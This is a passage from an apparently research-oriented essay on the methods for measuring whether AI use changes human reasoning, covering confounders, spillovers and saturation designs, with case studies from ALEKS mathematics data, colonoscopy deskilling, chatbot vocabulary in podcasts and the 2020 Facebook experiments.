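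The total score alone is not enough to tell these possibilities apart. With a loading of 1, a rise of 0.05 SD in the score could mean that ability fell by 0.10 and the intercept rose by 0.15, that ability rose by 0.05 and the intercept did not change, or that ability rose by 0.20 and stricter marking lowered the intercept by 0.15.

Anchor items, the shared questions that link two editions of a test, can help if they give no advantage to AI-style prose, as with a multiple-choice question about which of four studies supports a claim. If anchor scores fall by 0.10 SD while essay scores rise by 0.05 SD, the difference suggests an intercept shift of 0.15 SD in the essays. This assumes that both parts test the same ability and that the anchors have not become easier or harder. For instance, the postcard-and-pen puzzle no longer works as an anchor if chatbots have explained it to half the population.

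### What a correlation can establish

In *AI Tools in Society*, Gerlich (2025) surveyed 666 people and found that those who reported using AI more tended to score lower on critical thinking. Younger participants relied on AI more and had lower scores. The survey doesn't show whether AI use lowered the scores, since people who dislike careful analysis may turn to AI more often, and something related to age may affect both. With only one round of data, it also can't show whether anyone's thinking changed.

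Errors in the answers can make such a correlation look weaker or stronger than it is. Random errors weaken it:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of one measure × reliability of the other)

If the true correlation between AI use and quality of thinking were −0.50, and the two measures had reliabilities of 0.7 and 0.5, the survey would show a correlation of about −0.30. Errors that affect both measures can instead make the correlation look stronger. A person who wants to seem independent may understate her AI use and, if the measure of thinking relies on self-ratings, overstate how carefully she thinks. If enough people did this, heavy use and poor thinking would appear to go together even if AI had no effect on anyone.

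Comparing heavy and light AI users also requires a test that measures reasoning the same way in both groups (measurement invariance). If heavy users write in a style that markers reward, their essay scores will understate any deficit in reasoning. A survey like Gerlich's can still help identify groups worth following, and it could serve as a baseline for people who later use AI more.

### Remedies and their costs

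Supervision prevents AI from answering the questions, but it is expensive. Suppose a supervised test costs £50 a person and an online one £5. With £50,000 a round, researchers could test 1,000 people under supervision or 10,000 online. With a fresh sample each round, the smallest detectable change would be 0.125 SD for the supervised test and 0.040 SD for the online one. But if AI-written answers raised online scores by 0.06 SD between rounds, the online test would probably show a significant rise even if human ability had not changed. Recruiting more people would make this false result more likely.

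A supervised test can show whether an analyst is able to find an error in a source, but not whether she would look for one in her everyday work, when no one is watching.

Behavioural measures record what people do, so they don't depend on people noticing or admitting that they were influenced. Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, had participants judge whether groups of faces looked more happy or more sad. Participants completed 150 trials alone, then 300 in which they saw a biased AI's answer after giving their own. They changed their answer on about 33 per cent of the trials where the AI's answer differed from theirs, and on 0.3 per cent of those where it matched. Participants began with a small bias that faded after the first block of trials, so a shorter baseline would have given the wrong starting point.

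Judging faces is very different from writing a policy memo, so Lopez-Lopez and colleagues call for long-term studies of how people search, verify and act, including privacy-protecting logs of their behaviour. Such logs require consent, and people may work more carefully when they know they are being recorded. The logs can also be ambiguous. If the analyst opens fewer sources than she used to, she may be checking less, or her assistant's summaries may have improved enough that she needs fewer. To tell which, researchers could plant errors in some summaries and count how many she catches, though this means temporarily deceiving her.

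Anchor items cost little to run but are hard to protect. Test designers must keep them secret, which prevents outside researchers from inspecting them. Even then, a single participant with a phone can leak one. Once an item is online, AI systems can learn the answer and give it to future participants. Replacing the item then reintroduces link error.

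## Separating the effect of AI from other causes

Suppose a supervised test with well-protected anchor items shows that unaided reasoning has declined since 2022. The people who took it also lived through a pandemic, spent much of each day on their phones and, if they were young, attended schools that had changed how they taught. Each of these, rather than AI, could explain some or all of the decline.

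### Causes older than chatbots

How much of the 9-point fall in PISA mathematics scores between 2022 and 2025 could be due to AI depends on what scores would have done without it. Scores had already fallen by almost 15 points between 2018 and 2022, before OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. If they would otherwise have stayed level after 2022, AI could account for all 9 points. If they would have kept falling at the 2018–2022 rate of about 3.7 points a year, they would have lost about 11 points by 2025, so the actual fall was 2 points smaller than expected. If schools would instead have made up 5 points of a one-off pandemic loss, scores in 2025 were 14 points lower than they would have been.

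The pandemic's effects can also appear years later. A child who missed months of school at age eight in 2020 may take a college entrance test in about 2030, and any lasting gap in her reading or arithmetic will then lower her score in a year when nearly everyone uses AI.

Smartphones spread earlier and more gradually than AI chatbots, but many people now use chatbots on their phones. Someone who uses their phone almost constantly may use AI more and also have less uninterrupted time to think, so the effects of phones and AI are hard to separate even with detailed records of one person's day.

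Changes in schooling are partly a response to AI. If a school replaces essays written at home with short tests in class because of chatbots, even pupils who have never used a chatbot will get less practice at building a long argument. A ministry measuring AI's effect on its schools should include that loss, but a parent deciding whether to let a child use a chatbot should not, because the child will lose the practice either way.

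### Who chooses to use AI

People choose how much to use AI, so heavy users may differ from light users before AI has had any effect on them. Researchers call this self-selection. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem. In this four-week trial, 981 people were randomly assigned to text or voice versions of a chatbot and to different kinds of conversation, but they chose how much time to spend on it. The trial measured psychosocial outcomes, such as loneliness and contact with other people, so it is not evidence about reasoning.

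The assigned conditions had no significant effects overall, but people who chose to use the chatbot more fared worse. A survey without random assignment would have found only the link with heavier use, which readers could easily take as evidence that the chatbot did harm. Heavy use may have made people lonelier, but people who were already lonely may also have spent more time with the chatbot.

The null result is also limited because Fang and colleagues compared kinds of chatbot and conversation only with one another, so it cannot show the effect of having a chatbot compared with having none. The groups were also fairly small. With two groups of 327, a third of the participants each, the smallest detectable difference would be about 0.22 SD, before any gain in precision from the baseline. *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes a four-week experiment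 with more than 12,000 French adults, which found that conversations with a chatbot left people lonelier. An experiment with two groups of 6,000 could detect a difference of 0.05 SD.

Following people for longer can show whether a problem came before or after heavy use. Folk and Dunn surveyed 2,149 people over 12 months about loneliness and their use of chatbots for company, according to PsyPost's *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*. They suspect that easy conversations with AI crowd out more rewarding ones with people. But the order of events doesn't prove what caused the problem, since a divorce could lead someone to start using a chatbot and later to become lonelier. Similarly, tighter deadlines could lead the transport analyst to rely on her assistant and later to check fewer figures, even if the assistant had no influence on her checking.

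Even with random assignment, the size of an effect depends on what people in the control group do instead. The blogger benmtappin makes this point in *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?* about an experiment in which people discussed a personal conflict with either a flattering or a less flattering chatbot. The comparison isolates the effect of flattery, but not the effect of using a chatbot at all, because people without one might have talked to a friend or brooded alone. Likewise, an AI summary may weaken an analyst's grasp of a study she would otherwise have read in full, but improve her grasp of one she would never have opened.

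### Age, period and cohort

Reasoning scores may vary with people's age, with the calendar year and with the year of their birth. Age effects come from growing up or growing old. Period effects reach people of all ages in the same years, as a pandemic does, and cohort effects are particular to people born around the same time, for example because they had the same kind of schooling. The difficulty is that any two of these dates fix the third:

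age = year − birth year

Suppose researchers test two age groups in 2025 and again in 2035, and record the averages in SDs relative to 2025.

| Age at test | 2025 | 2035 |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0 (born 1995) | −0.2 (born 2005) |
| 40 | 0 (born 1985) | −0.2 (born 1995) |

One explanation is a period effect of −0.02 SD a year, meaning that something, perhaps AI, has been lowering everyone's scores at the same rate. But the same four numbers could arise with no period effect if people lose 0.02 SD with each year of age and those born each year start 0.02 SD below those born the year before. In 2025, the 40-year-olds have lost 0.2 SD more than the 30-year-olds through ageing but started 0.2 SD higher, so the two groups tie. By 2035, the people born in 1995 have lost 0.2 SD through ten years of ageing, and the new 30-year-olds started 0.2 SD below them, so both age groups score 0.2 SD lower than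 in 2025.

The general form shows why more data would not help:

score = a × age + p × year + c × birth year

Since age − year + birth year is always zero, adding any number to a and c and subtracting the same number from p leaves the scores unchanged. A linear trend therefore cannot be divided among age, period and cohort without an assumption from outside the data. For instance, if other research shows that this skill is stable between 30 and 40, then a is zero and the whole decline is a period effect. Any error in the assumption carries over into the answer. If ageing in fact lowers scores by 0.005 SD a year, the period effect is −0.015 SD a year instead of −0.02.

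PISA avoids age effects by always testing 15-year-olds, but birth year then equals the test year minus 15, so period and cohort effects cannot be separated. A sudden drop at every age in 2023 would be easier to interpret, because neither ageing nor differences between birth years would cause it. But people took up AI over several years, and a slow drift in reasoning looks much like a straight line. Even a clear period effect could come from something other than AI that reached everyone in the same years.

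### Word problems against graph problems

One way around these difficulties is to compare tasks that students can easily avoid by using AI with tasks that are harder to avoid this way, among similar students in the same months. Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues (2026) did this in *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, using data from ALEKS, an online mathematics platform that more than four million students use each year. Their main dataset covers 3.2 million learning interactions from summer 2015 to summer 2025, at levels from Grade 5 (about age ten) to college algebra.

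A student can paste a word problem into a chatbot and copy back the answer within seconds. A graph problem has no complete text to paste, because the student has to read a plot and move parts of it on the screen. To sort the problems, one of the researchers labelled 100 by hand, and a language model then classified the full set. The model agreed with 86 per cent of the hand labels. Misclassified problems make the two groups more alike, which would usually shrink the estimated difference between them.

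The method, difference-in-differences, is the earlier subtraction, with word problems in place of the AI group and graph problems in place of the control group. A pandemic, or an update to the platform, that slowed students equally on both would cancel out. Rismanchian and colleagues estimated the difference with the equation

average log time = topic + quarter + β × (quarters since ChatGPT's release, for word problems only)

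The topic term accounts for some topics always taking longer, and the quarter term accounts for anything that affects every problem in the same three months. The coefficient β measures the extra change in time spent on word problems each quarter, which is proportional because the model uses the logarithm of time. For college students, β was −0.0284, an extra fall of about 2.8 per cent per quarter. Over eleven quarters that compounds to 0.972¹¹ ≈ 0.73, a fall of about 27 per cent.

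| Students | Time on word problems relative to graph problems, after 11 quarters | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Grade 5 | −1.3% | −8.8% to +6.7% |
| Middle school | −9.0% | −14.9% to −2.9% |
| High school | −31.3% | −37.3% to −25.4% |
| College | −26.9% | −34.2% to −19.0% |

The time students spent on graph problems stayed stable in every group. Older students do more of their work alone, so the larger falls in high school and college fit the explanation that students were pasting problems into chatbots.

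Difference-in-differences assumes parallel trends, meaning that without AI, the time students took on the two kinds of problem would have changed at the same rate. The trends in these data were not quite parallel before ChatGPT. College students were getting slower on word problems relative to graph problems by about 0.7 per cent a quarter, and high-school students by about 0.5 per cent. Projecting those trends forward raises the estimated falls to 36 and 37 per cent. But Rismanchian and colleagues caution that the earlier movements looked partly cyclical, and they base their main claims on separate data from supervised tests, where they found no such trend.

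### Supervised tests and retention

Students might have spent less time on word problems only because they had become more efficient. To check this, Rismanchian and colleagues used data from the ALEKS placement test, which more than 400 American colleges and universities use to place new students in mathematics courses. Some students take the test under supervision at a testing centre, and others take it remotely without supervision. In 12.2 million response times, unsupervised students became 11.6 per cent faster on word problems relative to graph problems over the eleven quarters. The estimated change for supervised students was almost exactly zero, with a confidence interval of about 3 per cent either way. If students had become more efficient at word problems, the supervised students should have become faster too.

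Students usually take the placement test once without supervision, practise on the platform, and then take it again. The retention analysis covers this second test. ALEKS normally chooses questions based on a student's earlier answers, which would make results hard to compare between years. However, one question in 30 is an extra that ALEKS assigns regardless of those answers. The analysis uses only these extra questions, which leaves 6,698 supervised answers to 66 questions, from mid-2020 to the end of 2025.

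In these supervised tests, the odds of answering a word problem correctly fell by 25 per cent relative to graph problems over eleven quarters, with a confidence interval from 2 to 44 per cent. In unsupervised tests, the odds rose by 85 per cent.

The supervised result is close to the conventional 5 per cent threshold for statistical significance. Rismanchian and colleagues shuffled the "word" and "graph" labels at random 1,000 times. An effect at least as large as the real one appeared in 5.6 per cent of the shuffles, or in 2.7 per cent when they swapped labels only between questions of similar difficulty.

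Odds are easy to misread. FutureEd's *Math Students May Learn Less Using AI* reports that the share of word problems answered correctly under supervision fell from about 80 to about 60 per cent, and describes this as a fall of roughly 25 per cent in the odds. The two cannot be the same quantity, because

odds = share correct / share not correct

At 80 per cent correct, the odds are 80/20 = 4. A fall of 25 per cent brings them to 3, or 75 per cent correct. At 60 per cent correct, the odds are 1.5, a fall of 62.5 per cent from 4. The drop from 80 to 60 is a 25 per cent fall in the share of correct answers, which may explain the mix-up. The press figures also describe word problems alone, whereas the paper's estimate is relative to graph problems.

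If the share correct started at 80 per cent, the paper's confidence interval would put the later share between about 69 and just under 80 per cent. A common approximation converts an odds ratio to SDs by multiplying its natural logarithm by 0.55. By that rule, the fall is about 0.16 SD in just under three years, or 0.06 SD a year, which is three times the 0.02 SD a year assumed in the earlier calculations. The confidence interval for the total fall runs from 0.01 to 0.32 SD, so the true rate could be well below 0.02 SD a year or about twice the estimate.

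### What could still break the ALEKS design

FutureEd argues that the pandemic, weaker preparation in high school or digital distraction should have lowered performance on graph problems too. This holds for causes that affect all mathematics equally, but word problems also require reading. The OECD average fell more in reading than in mathematics between 2015 and 2025, so weaker reading could have lowered scores on word problems while leaving scores on graph problems almost unchanged. Supervised students did not take longer over word problems, which counts somewhat against this explanation, though a weak reader may misunderstand a question without slowing down.

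Rismanchian and colleagues rely heavily on the contrast between supervised and unsupervised tests. They argue that AI is the only cause they can identify that would lower supervised scores and raise unsupervised ones. But two causes acting together could do so. Chatbots would raise unsupervised scores by answering the questions, whatever the students had learned, while weaker reading could lower supervised scores. The contrast is therefore strong evidence that students used AI during unsupervised tests, but weaker evidence that using AI during practice caused them to learn less. Testing students on long written problems that chatbots cannot solve would help decide between these explanations, because poor reading would lower scores on those problems too.

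The retention data also have no baseline from before the pandemic. Removing the quarters up to mid-2021 barely changes the estimate but leaves only six quarters before ChatGPT. It also cannot remove the delayed effects of disrupted schooling on students who reached college later. The check for earlier trends found none, but with about 300 supervised answers a quarter, it could easily have missed a modest one.

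The students who take supervised tests may have changed as well. If colleges responded to chatbots by supervising more students, the later results would include some who would once have taken the test at home. This would bias the comparison only if those students were weaker at word problems in particular, as students with limited English might be.

Graph problems are a good control only while AI does not affect them. A student can give an AI a photograph of a graph, and AI systems that operate a web browser may be able to complete the whole exercise. If AI use also reduced what students learned from graph problems, the difference between the two kinds of problem would understate the loss. If it reduced learning from both equally, the estimated effect would be zero.

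The data also cannot connect one student's AI use to that student's later score. The study times come from students in ALEKS courses, while the retention results come from a different population taking placement tests, and the researchers did not observe AI use in either group. The paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and four of its five authors work for McGraw Hill, which owns ALEKS. The evidence on study time is much stronger than the evidence on retention, which is based on far fewer answers and is more open to other explanations.

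### Endoscopists before and after AI

The evidence that doctors lose skill after working with AI comes mainly from a simpler before-and-after design. Budzyń and colleagues studied colonoscopies (camera examinations of the bowel) at four centres in Poland that had introduced an AI system that points out possible growths. They compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the system was introduced and the three months after. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports that 19 experienced doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4 per cent of 795 examinations before and 22.4 per cent of 648 after. The fall was 6 percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

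This study has no control group, so its estimate includes the effect of everything else that changed between the two periods. The review lists general trends, seasonal variation and changes in the mix of patients as possible explanations. The mix of patients is a particular concern if doctors began sending higher-risk patients to the rooms with AI, which would leave fewer growths to find in the other rooms.

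Norwegian data indicate how large such a shift would have to be to explain the whole fall in detection. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports polyps of at least 5 millimetres in about 56 per cent of patients under surveillance for earlier polyps or cancer, and in about 30 per cent of those examined because of symptoms. At those rates, the share of surveillance patients would have to drop by 22 percentage points to lower detection by 6 points. A change that large would probably be noticed, and Budzyń and colleagues still found lower detection after adjusting for other factors. But a smaller shift could explain part of the fall.

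Pedersen and colleagues ran a trial in which 13 doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI. The less experienced doctors found polyps in 31.9 per cent of examinations before, 39.5 per cent with AI and 36.3 per cent afterwards. The experienced doctors' rates were 28.3, 26.7 and 27.2 per cent. Neither group's rate after AI differed significantly from its rate before.

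The two studies measured unaided performance at different times, when the Polish doctors were still using AI in some other examinations and after the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may fade once doctors stop using AI. The results may also conflict less than they seem. The adjusted odds ratio in the Polish study was 0.69, with a confidence interval from 0.53 to 0.89, and the interval for the experienced Norwegian doctors was 0.76 to 1.12. A true value of 0.8, which would mean a modest loss, lies within both intervals.

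The Norwegian trial lacks a control group too, and its phases came in a fixed order. For the less experienced doctors, the examinations after AI took place an average of 17 months later than those before it. Ordinary experience could have improved their skill over that time and hidden a loss caused by AI. Several of them also performed only a few examinations in the last phase. Introducing the AI at different centres on randomly chosen dates would solve much of the timing problem, because the centres still waiting could show how detection rates change without it.

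Training with AI may also build skill. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that doctors trained with AI had better results in their later independent work than doctors trained conventionally. The study was retrospective and included only six doctors, so differences in individual talent could easily produce this result.

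### Chatbot words in unscripted speech

Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, used words instead of people as controls, so they did not need a group untouched by AI. They had language models edit human-written texts and identified the words that the models added unusually often, such as "delve". They tracked these words in 824,634 podcast episodes, keeping only conversations that appeared to be unscripted, because a script may contain a chatbot's words.

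Each word was compared with a synthetic control, a weighted average of other words' frequencies that had closely tracked the word's own frequency before ChatGPT's release. The weights cannot be negative and must add up to one. Suppose, for simplicity, that an equal mix of two words matched "delve" closely for six years, and that those words now occur in 1.2 and 0.8 per cent of episodes. Without ChatGPT, "delve" would be expected to occur in 1 per cent of episodes, the average of the two. If it actually occurs in 1.44 per cent, its use is 44 per cent higher than expected.

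That was in fact the size of the rise in science and technology podcasts between 13 and 18 months after the release, with a confidence interval from 22 to 63 per cent. The increases in education and business podcasts were about 30 per cent, and there was a slight decline in sports podcasts.

Attributing the gap to ChatGPT requires three assumptions. Speakers must not have changed their vocabulary in anticipation of the release, the match before the release must be close and long-lasting, and ChatGPT must not have affected the comparison words. The third is the hardest to guarantee, because a chatbot could influence the whole language. To make it more plausible, Yakura and colleagues chose comparison words that ChatGPT uses about as often as people do, and left out close synonyms. If "delve" replaced "explore", using "explore" as a comparison word would exaggerate the effect.

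They also ran placebo tests, repeating the calculation where there should be no effect. When they treated each of 100 comparison words as if it were the affected one, none diverged from its control as sharply as "delve" did, relative to how closely each had matched its control before ChatGPT's release. When they assumed one of 28 earlier release dates instead, the words most characteristic of ChatGPT showed no average change. This makes it unlikely that the models had simply picked up words that were already becoming fashionable.

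A randomised experiment with 496 people supports the causal claim. Participants played a picture game with a chatbot that consistently used one of two synonyms, such as "mug" or "cup". After a three-minute distraction, they described new pictures aloud without the chatbot. Their use of a word was 36 percentage points higher when the chatbot had used it. Only 15 participants had noticed the chatbot's word choice.

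Use of "delve" peaked around mid-2024 and later fell to 15 per cent below the expected level in science and technology podcasts and 35 per cent below it in a general sample. Yakura and colleagues suggest that speakers began to avoid the word once it became known as a sign of AI writing. That would also be an effect of AI, but in the opposite direction. Other words, such as "meticulous" and "showcase", stayed more common. A study that compared only 2022 with 2026 would have missed the rise of "delve" and recorded a decline.

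Adopting a word is not a change in reasoning, so a similar study of reasoning would need a habit that can be traced as clearly to AI. Checking fewer figures is a poor candidate, because tighter deadlines could have the same effect. A distinctive way of ordering an argument might work better if one model used it far more than people do. Researchers could then look for a change around the release of a new model version. But such habits can disappear quickly. Editing by GPT-3.5 raised the odds of "delve" appearing in scientific abstracts about 380-fold, while editing by GPT-5 slightly lowered them. Researchers would therefore have to record each model's habits while people are still using that model.

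## Tracing a change to one system when nearly everyone uses AI

Suppose researchers have ruled out older trends and self-selection, and can say that AI changed how people reason. A regulator or developer would usually also want to know whether one product, or even one design choice, caused the change. Each claim needs its own counterfactual. The counterfactual for AI as a whole is the same people in a world without AI. For a product, it is the same people without that product but with every other AI system still available. For a design choice, it is the same people using the same product with one thing altered, such as having the assistant ask the transport analyst for her own view before it drafts anything.

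Narrower claims probably involve smaller effects. If AI as a whole lowered test scores by 0.06 SD, one product might account for 0.02 SD of that and one of its features for 0.005. By the earlier formula for comparing two samples, a randomised trial would need about 4,400 people in each group to detect the first effect, 39,000 for the second and 627,000 for the third. These numbers assume that AI does not affect the control group, an assumption that becomes less realistic as more people use AI.

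### When AI affects the control group too

People who never open a chatbot still read reports and news stories that others drafted with one. They take classes that teachers have redesigned around AI, and they talk to friends and colleagues who use it. A trial can stop its control group from using an assistant, but it can't remove these other influences.

Take an invented population in which the average score on a reasoning test would be 100 points without AI. Now 80 per cent of people use it. Users average 94 and non-users 96, and the two groups would have scored the same if nobody had AI. Three different effects follow from these numbers:

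- **Direct effect:** what using AI does to a person while everyone around them goes on using it as before. Here it is 94 − 96 = −2 points.
- **Spillover:** what AI does to people who don't use it, through those who do. Here it is 96 − 100 = −4 points.
- **Total effect on users:** the difference between their present score and their score in a world without AI. Here it is 94 − 100 = −6 points.

A randomised trial within this population would compare 94 with 96 and find a loss of 2 points, a third of the total loss. That would answer the parent's earlier question about one child, but not the ministry's question about all its schools.

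A trial can even get the direction of the total effect wrong. If users averaged 98 and non-users 96, the trial would show a 2-point benefit from AI, although both groups would be below the baseline of 100. Spillovers can also be beneficial. If users learned to argue better and their colleagues learned from them, users might average 104 and non-users 103, and a trial would measure only 1 point of the 4-point gain.

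Spillovers can be larger than the direct effect. *Social influence and political mobilization*, a study of Facebook messages encouraging people to vote, describes an earlier experiment with 61 million users during the 2010 US congressional election. By comparing friends of people who received the message with friends of people who did not, the researchers estimated that it indirectly led about 280,000 more people to vote, compared with about 60,000 directly. The indirect effect was limited to close friends. A trial that ignored friends would have missed most of the message's effect, though reasoning habits may spread less easily than a decision to vote.

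### Randomising the share of users

One remedy is to vary how many people use AI in different communities. *Optimal design of experiments in the presence of interference* (Baird, Bohren and colleagues, 2018) defines a randomised saturation design, in which researchers randomly assign each group a share of people to treat, then randomly choose who in the group is treated. The groups could be schools, firms or towns.

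If spillovers in the invented population grew in proportion to the share of users, and the direct effect stayed at −2, such an experiment with schools would give these averages:

| Share of pupils using AI | Non-users | Users |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | none |
| 40% | 98 | 96 |
| 80% | 96 | 94 |

Comparing users with non-users in the same school still gives −2. Comparing non-users in different schools shows the spillover. Comparing users in the 80 per cent schools with pupils in the schools without AI gives the total of −6.

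Cai, Pouget-Abadie and Airoldi (2022) point out in *Optimizing Randomized and Deterministic Saturation Designs under Interference* that more familiar experiments are special cases of this design. If every school has the same share of users, researchers can measure only the direct effect at that share. If some schools give AI to everyone and others to no one, researchers can measure the total effect but cannot separate the direct effect from the spillover.

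The main cost comes from randomising whole groups, which adds error for the same reason that sampling whole schools does. The required sample grows by a factor of

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where m is the number of pupils tested per school and ρ is the share of the variation in scores that lies between schools. With 30 pupils per school and the 31 per cent that the OECD found for science, the factor is about 10. A comparison that would need 1,000 separately randomised pupils in each group then needs about 10,000, from more than 330 schools. Baseline tests would reduce this number. But Baird and colleagues also show that the better a design can identify spillovers, the less power it has to detect the average effect of the treatment.

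The method also assumes that spillovers stay inside each group, a condition that *Experimentation for homogeneous policy change* (2021) calls partial interference. But pupils at a school without AI still read the internet and have friends elsewhere. If those influences had lowered their average from 100 to 97, while users in the 80 per cent schools averaged 94, the estimated total would be 3 points instead of 6.

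Few schools could keep AI use at zero for years. Researchers might be able to vary the share of pupils who use AI only between 50 and 90 per cent, for example by paying for subscriptions in some schools, and would then have to extrapolate to zero. This works if spillovers grow steadily with the share of users. If most of the spillover arises as the first fifth of pupils start using AI, say because teachers redesign their courses at that point, the extrapolation will miss it.

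### What blurs one product's share

Many people use more than one assistant. Suppose an analyst has one in her office software and another on her phone, and either alone is enough to make her stop checking figures. A trial that removed only one of them would correctly find no effect, but removing both would restore her habit of checking. The effects of individual products therefore may not add up to the effect of AI as a whole.

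During a study, a developer may also replace the model behind an assistant, or rewrite its standing instructions, without changing the product's name. Wardle, Brown and Scales (2026), in *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM-Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation*, ask whether the intervention in a chatbot study is the prompt, the model, the course of the conversation, or what the person and the system produce together. Their example is DebunkBot, a chatbot that researchers set up to talk people out of conspiracy theories. It produced 1.4 million words from a one-paragraph prompt, and often used techniques from motivational interviewing, a counselling method, that the prompt had not mentioned. A different model given the same prompt might have behaved differently. Wardle and colleagues warn against attributing such effects to "AI" in general, and recommend that researchers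 publish their prompts and model versions and repeat their tests with variations of both.

AI built into other software makes it harder to know who is exposed. Google shows AI-generated summaries, called AI Overviews, above many of its search results. Tom's Guide's *Tired of Google's AI Overviews?* reports that they reach over 2 billion people a month. *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic* (Agarwal and Sen, 2026) found them on about 42 per cent of the searches it recorded in early 2026. Someone who truthfully reports never using a chatbot may still read these summaries every day. If half of the supposed non-users in the invented population read them, and were affected as much as chatbot users, the supposed non-users would average 95 instead of 96, and the estimated direct effect would be −1 instead of −2.

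Even two users of the same version receive different treatments, because the system adapts to what each person types and may draw on their earlier conversations. If an assistant raised scores by 3 points for people who asked it to criticise their drafts and lowered them by 3 points for an equal number who asked it to write the drafts, the average effect would be zero. Randomising access to the product would estimate that average correctly, but the average would not describe the effect on either group.

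### The 2020 experiments on Facebook and Instagram

Researchers studying social media have already faced several of these problems. During the 2020 US presidential election, academics and Meta employees changed what consenting Facebook and Instagram users saw and measured the effects on their political attitudes.

*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) describes a three-month experiment that replaced the usual algorithmic ranking of posts with a feed that showed the newest first. Content from untrustworthy sources, which made up 2.6 per cent of Facebook feeds on average, rose by 68.8 per cent, according to CSMaP's *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study*. Time spent on Facebook fell by 21 per cent, according to the blog post *New research on social media during the 2020 election, and my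 predictions*. Political knowledge and polarisation did not change significantly.

Two other three-month experiments had similar results. In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) reduced the share of content from politically like-minded sources from 53.7 to 36.2 per cent. Among 23,377 users, they found no measurable effect on eight attitude measures and could rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more. In the third experiment, removing all reshared posts from the feeds of a random subset of 23,000 Facebook users also had no detectable effect on beliefs or opinions, according to Princeton's school of public affairs (Princeton SPIA, 2023).

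The fourth experiment removed access to the whole product. In *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election*, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2024) recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users. They paid 27 per cent of them to deactivate their accounts for six weeks and the rest for one week, so the groups differed for five weeks. Leaving Facebook reduced knowledge of recent news by 0.098 SD. It may also have made people slightly better at telling true stories from misinformation, by 0.042 SD, though this was not significant after correction for the number of tests. The overall knowledge index barely changed because it combined these opposite changes with a third component. A single reasoning score could also hide a gain in one skill and a loss in another.

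People who deactivated Facebook spent more time on Instagram, other social apps and news apps. The increase equalled about 26 per cent of the time that the control group spent in the Facebook app. Among people who deactivated Instagram, the figure was 57 per cent, nearly all of it on other social apps. If an experiment took away one AI assistant, people might well turn to another.

The effects on polarisation were close to zero, but this is only weak evidence against slow change. Allcott and colleagues cite an estimate that dislike of the opposing party has grown by 0.021 SD a year in the United States since 1978. Even if Facebook were responsible for all the recent growth, and leaving it reversed that growth at the same rate, five weeks away would reduce polarisation by only 0.002 SD. The confidence interval for the effect of leaving Facebook ran from almost zero to a reduction of 0.062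 SD. The experiment could therefore rule out a large, fast effect, but not a contribution to slow change. Nyhan and colleagues also note that their design cannot capture cumulative effects over years.

The experiment could not measure Facebook's total effect either, because participants who left Facebook still lived among people who used it and read news outlets that had adapted to it. Allcott and colleagues acknowledge that deactivating many users at once could have broader effects on how people get information and what the media cover. The participants were also unusual. Meta invited 10.6 million Facebook users, and fewer than one in 500 ended up in the main sample.

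### The dispute over the control feed

The chronological-feed experiment used Facebook's ordinary ranking as its comparison, but that ranking changed during the study. *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues, 2024) points out that Meta introduced 63 emergency "break-glass" changes around the election to reduce the spread of claims about voter fraud. The original paper did not report these changes.

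Using a different Meta dataset, Bagchi and colleagues found that the share of news views going to untrustworthy sources fell by about 24 per cent in a period that overlapped with the experiment. The original study had found 40.9 per cent less untrustworthy content in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one. If the emergency changes caused the whole 24 per cent drop, lasted throughout the experiment and affected only the algorithmic feed, the ordinary algorithm's advantage would have been about 22 per cent:

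1 − (1 − 0.409)/(1 − 0.24) ≈ 0.22

This calculation is only a rough guide because the changes came partway through the study and the two teams defined untrustworthy content differently. Bagchi and colleagues say only that the changes may explain a considerable part of the gap.

Because Guess and colleagues assigned the feeds at random, their comparison of the chronological feed with Facebook's algorithm as it operated in those months is still valid. But it can't establish how the two would compare in a normal month. The criticism also applies more directly to what people saw than to the finding that their attitudes did not change. A trial of an AI assistant would have an equivalent problem if a model update reached the control group halfway through without the researchers knowing.

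Later changes to a platform can also make an accurate result outdated. Munger notes in *Is The Best Social Science Good Enough?* that Instagram moved to a much more algorithmic feed in 2021, between the experiment and its publication. He doubts that anyone could repeat the studies, because both the platforms and Meta's willingness to cooperate have changed.

### Holdouts run by developers

In a holdout, a developer withholds a feature from a small random share of users and compares them with everyone else. This is the most practical way to test a single design choice, because few outside researchers could recruit 627,000 people per group. A company with 100 million users could reach that number by withholding the feature from less than 1 per cent of them. The company could also keep the model fixed for both groups, or at least record when the model changed.

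A holdout measures the direct effect of a feature in a world that has already adjusted to it. In *More on experimental equilibrium effects*, the blogger squidgetx (2023) describes an internal experiment in which a social media company turned off ranking for a few users for several weeks. Those users spent less time on the platform and engaged less with its content. squidgetx objects that ranking had for years influenced what people posted, so the experiment could not show what the platform would be like without it. This is one person's account of an unnamed company, but the same problem could arise with AI. If a firm turned off email summaries for 1 per cent of its staff, those staff would struggle with long messages from colleagues who now assume everyone reads the summary. The feature would look more useful than it would have before people began writing that way.

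Another limitation is that the internal experiment's measure of benefit, time on the platform, does not measure reasoning. To measure reasoning, a developer would have to invite people from both groups to take an unaided test, and only some would accept. A feature that made people rely on the assistant more might also make them want to keep using the product, which would give the company a commercial reason not to publish a bad result.

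### Browser extensions

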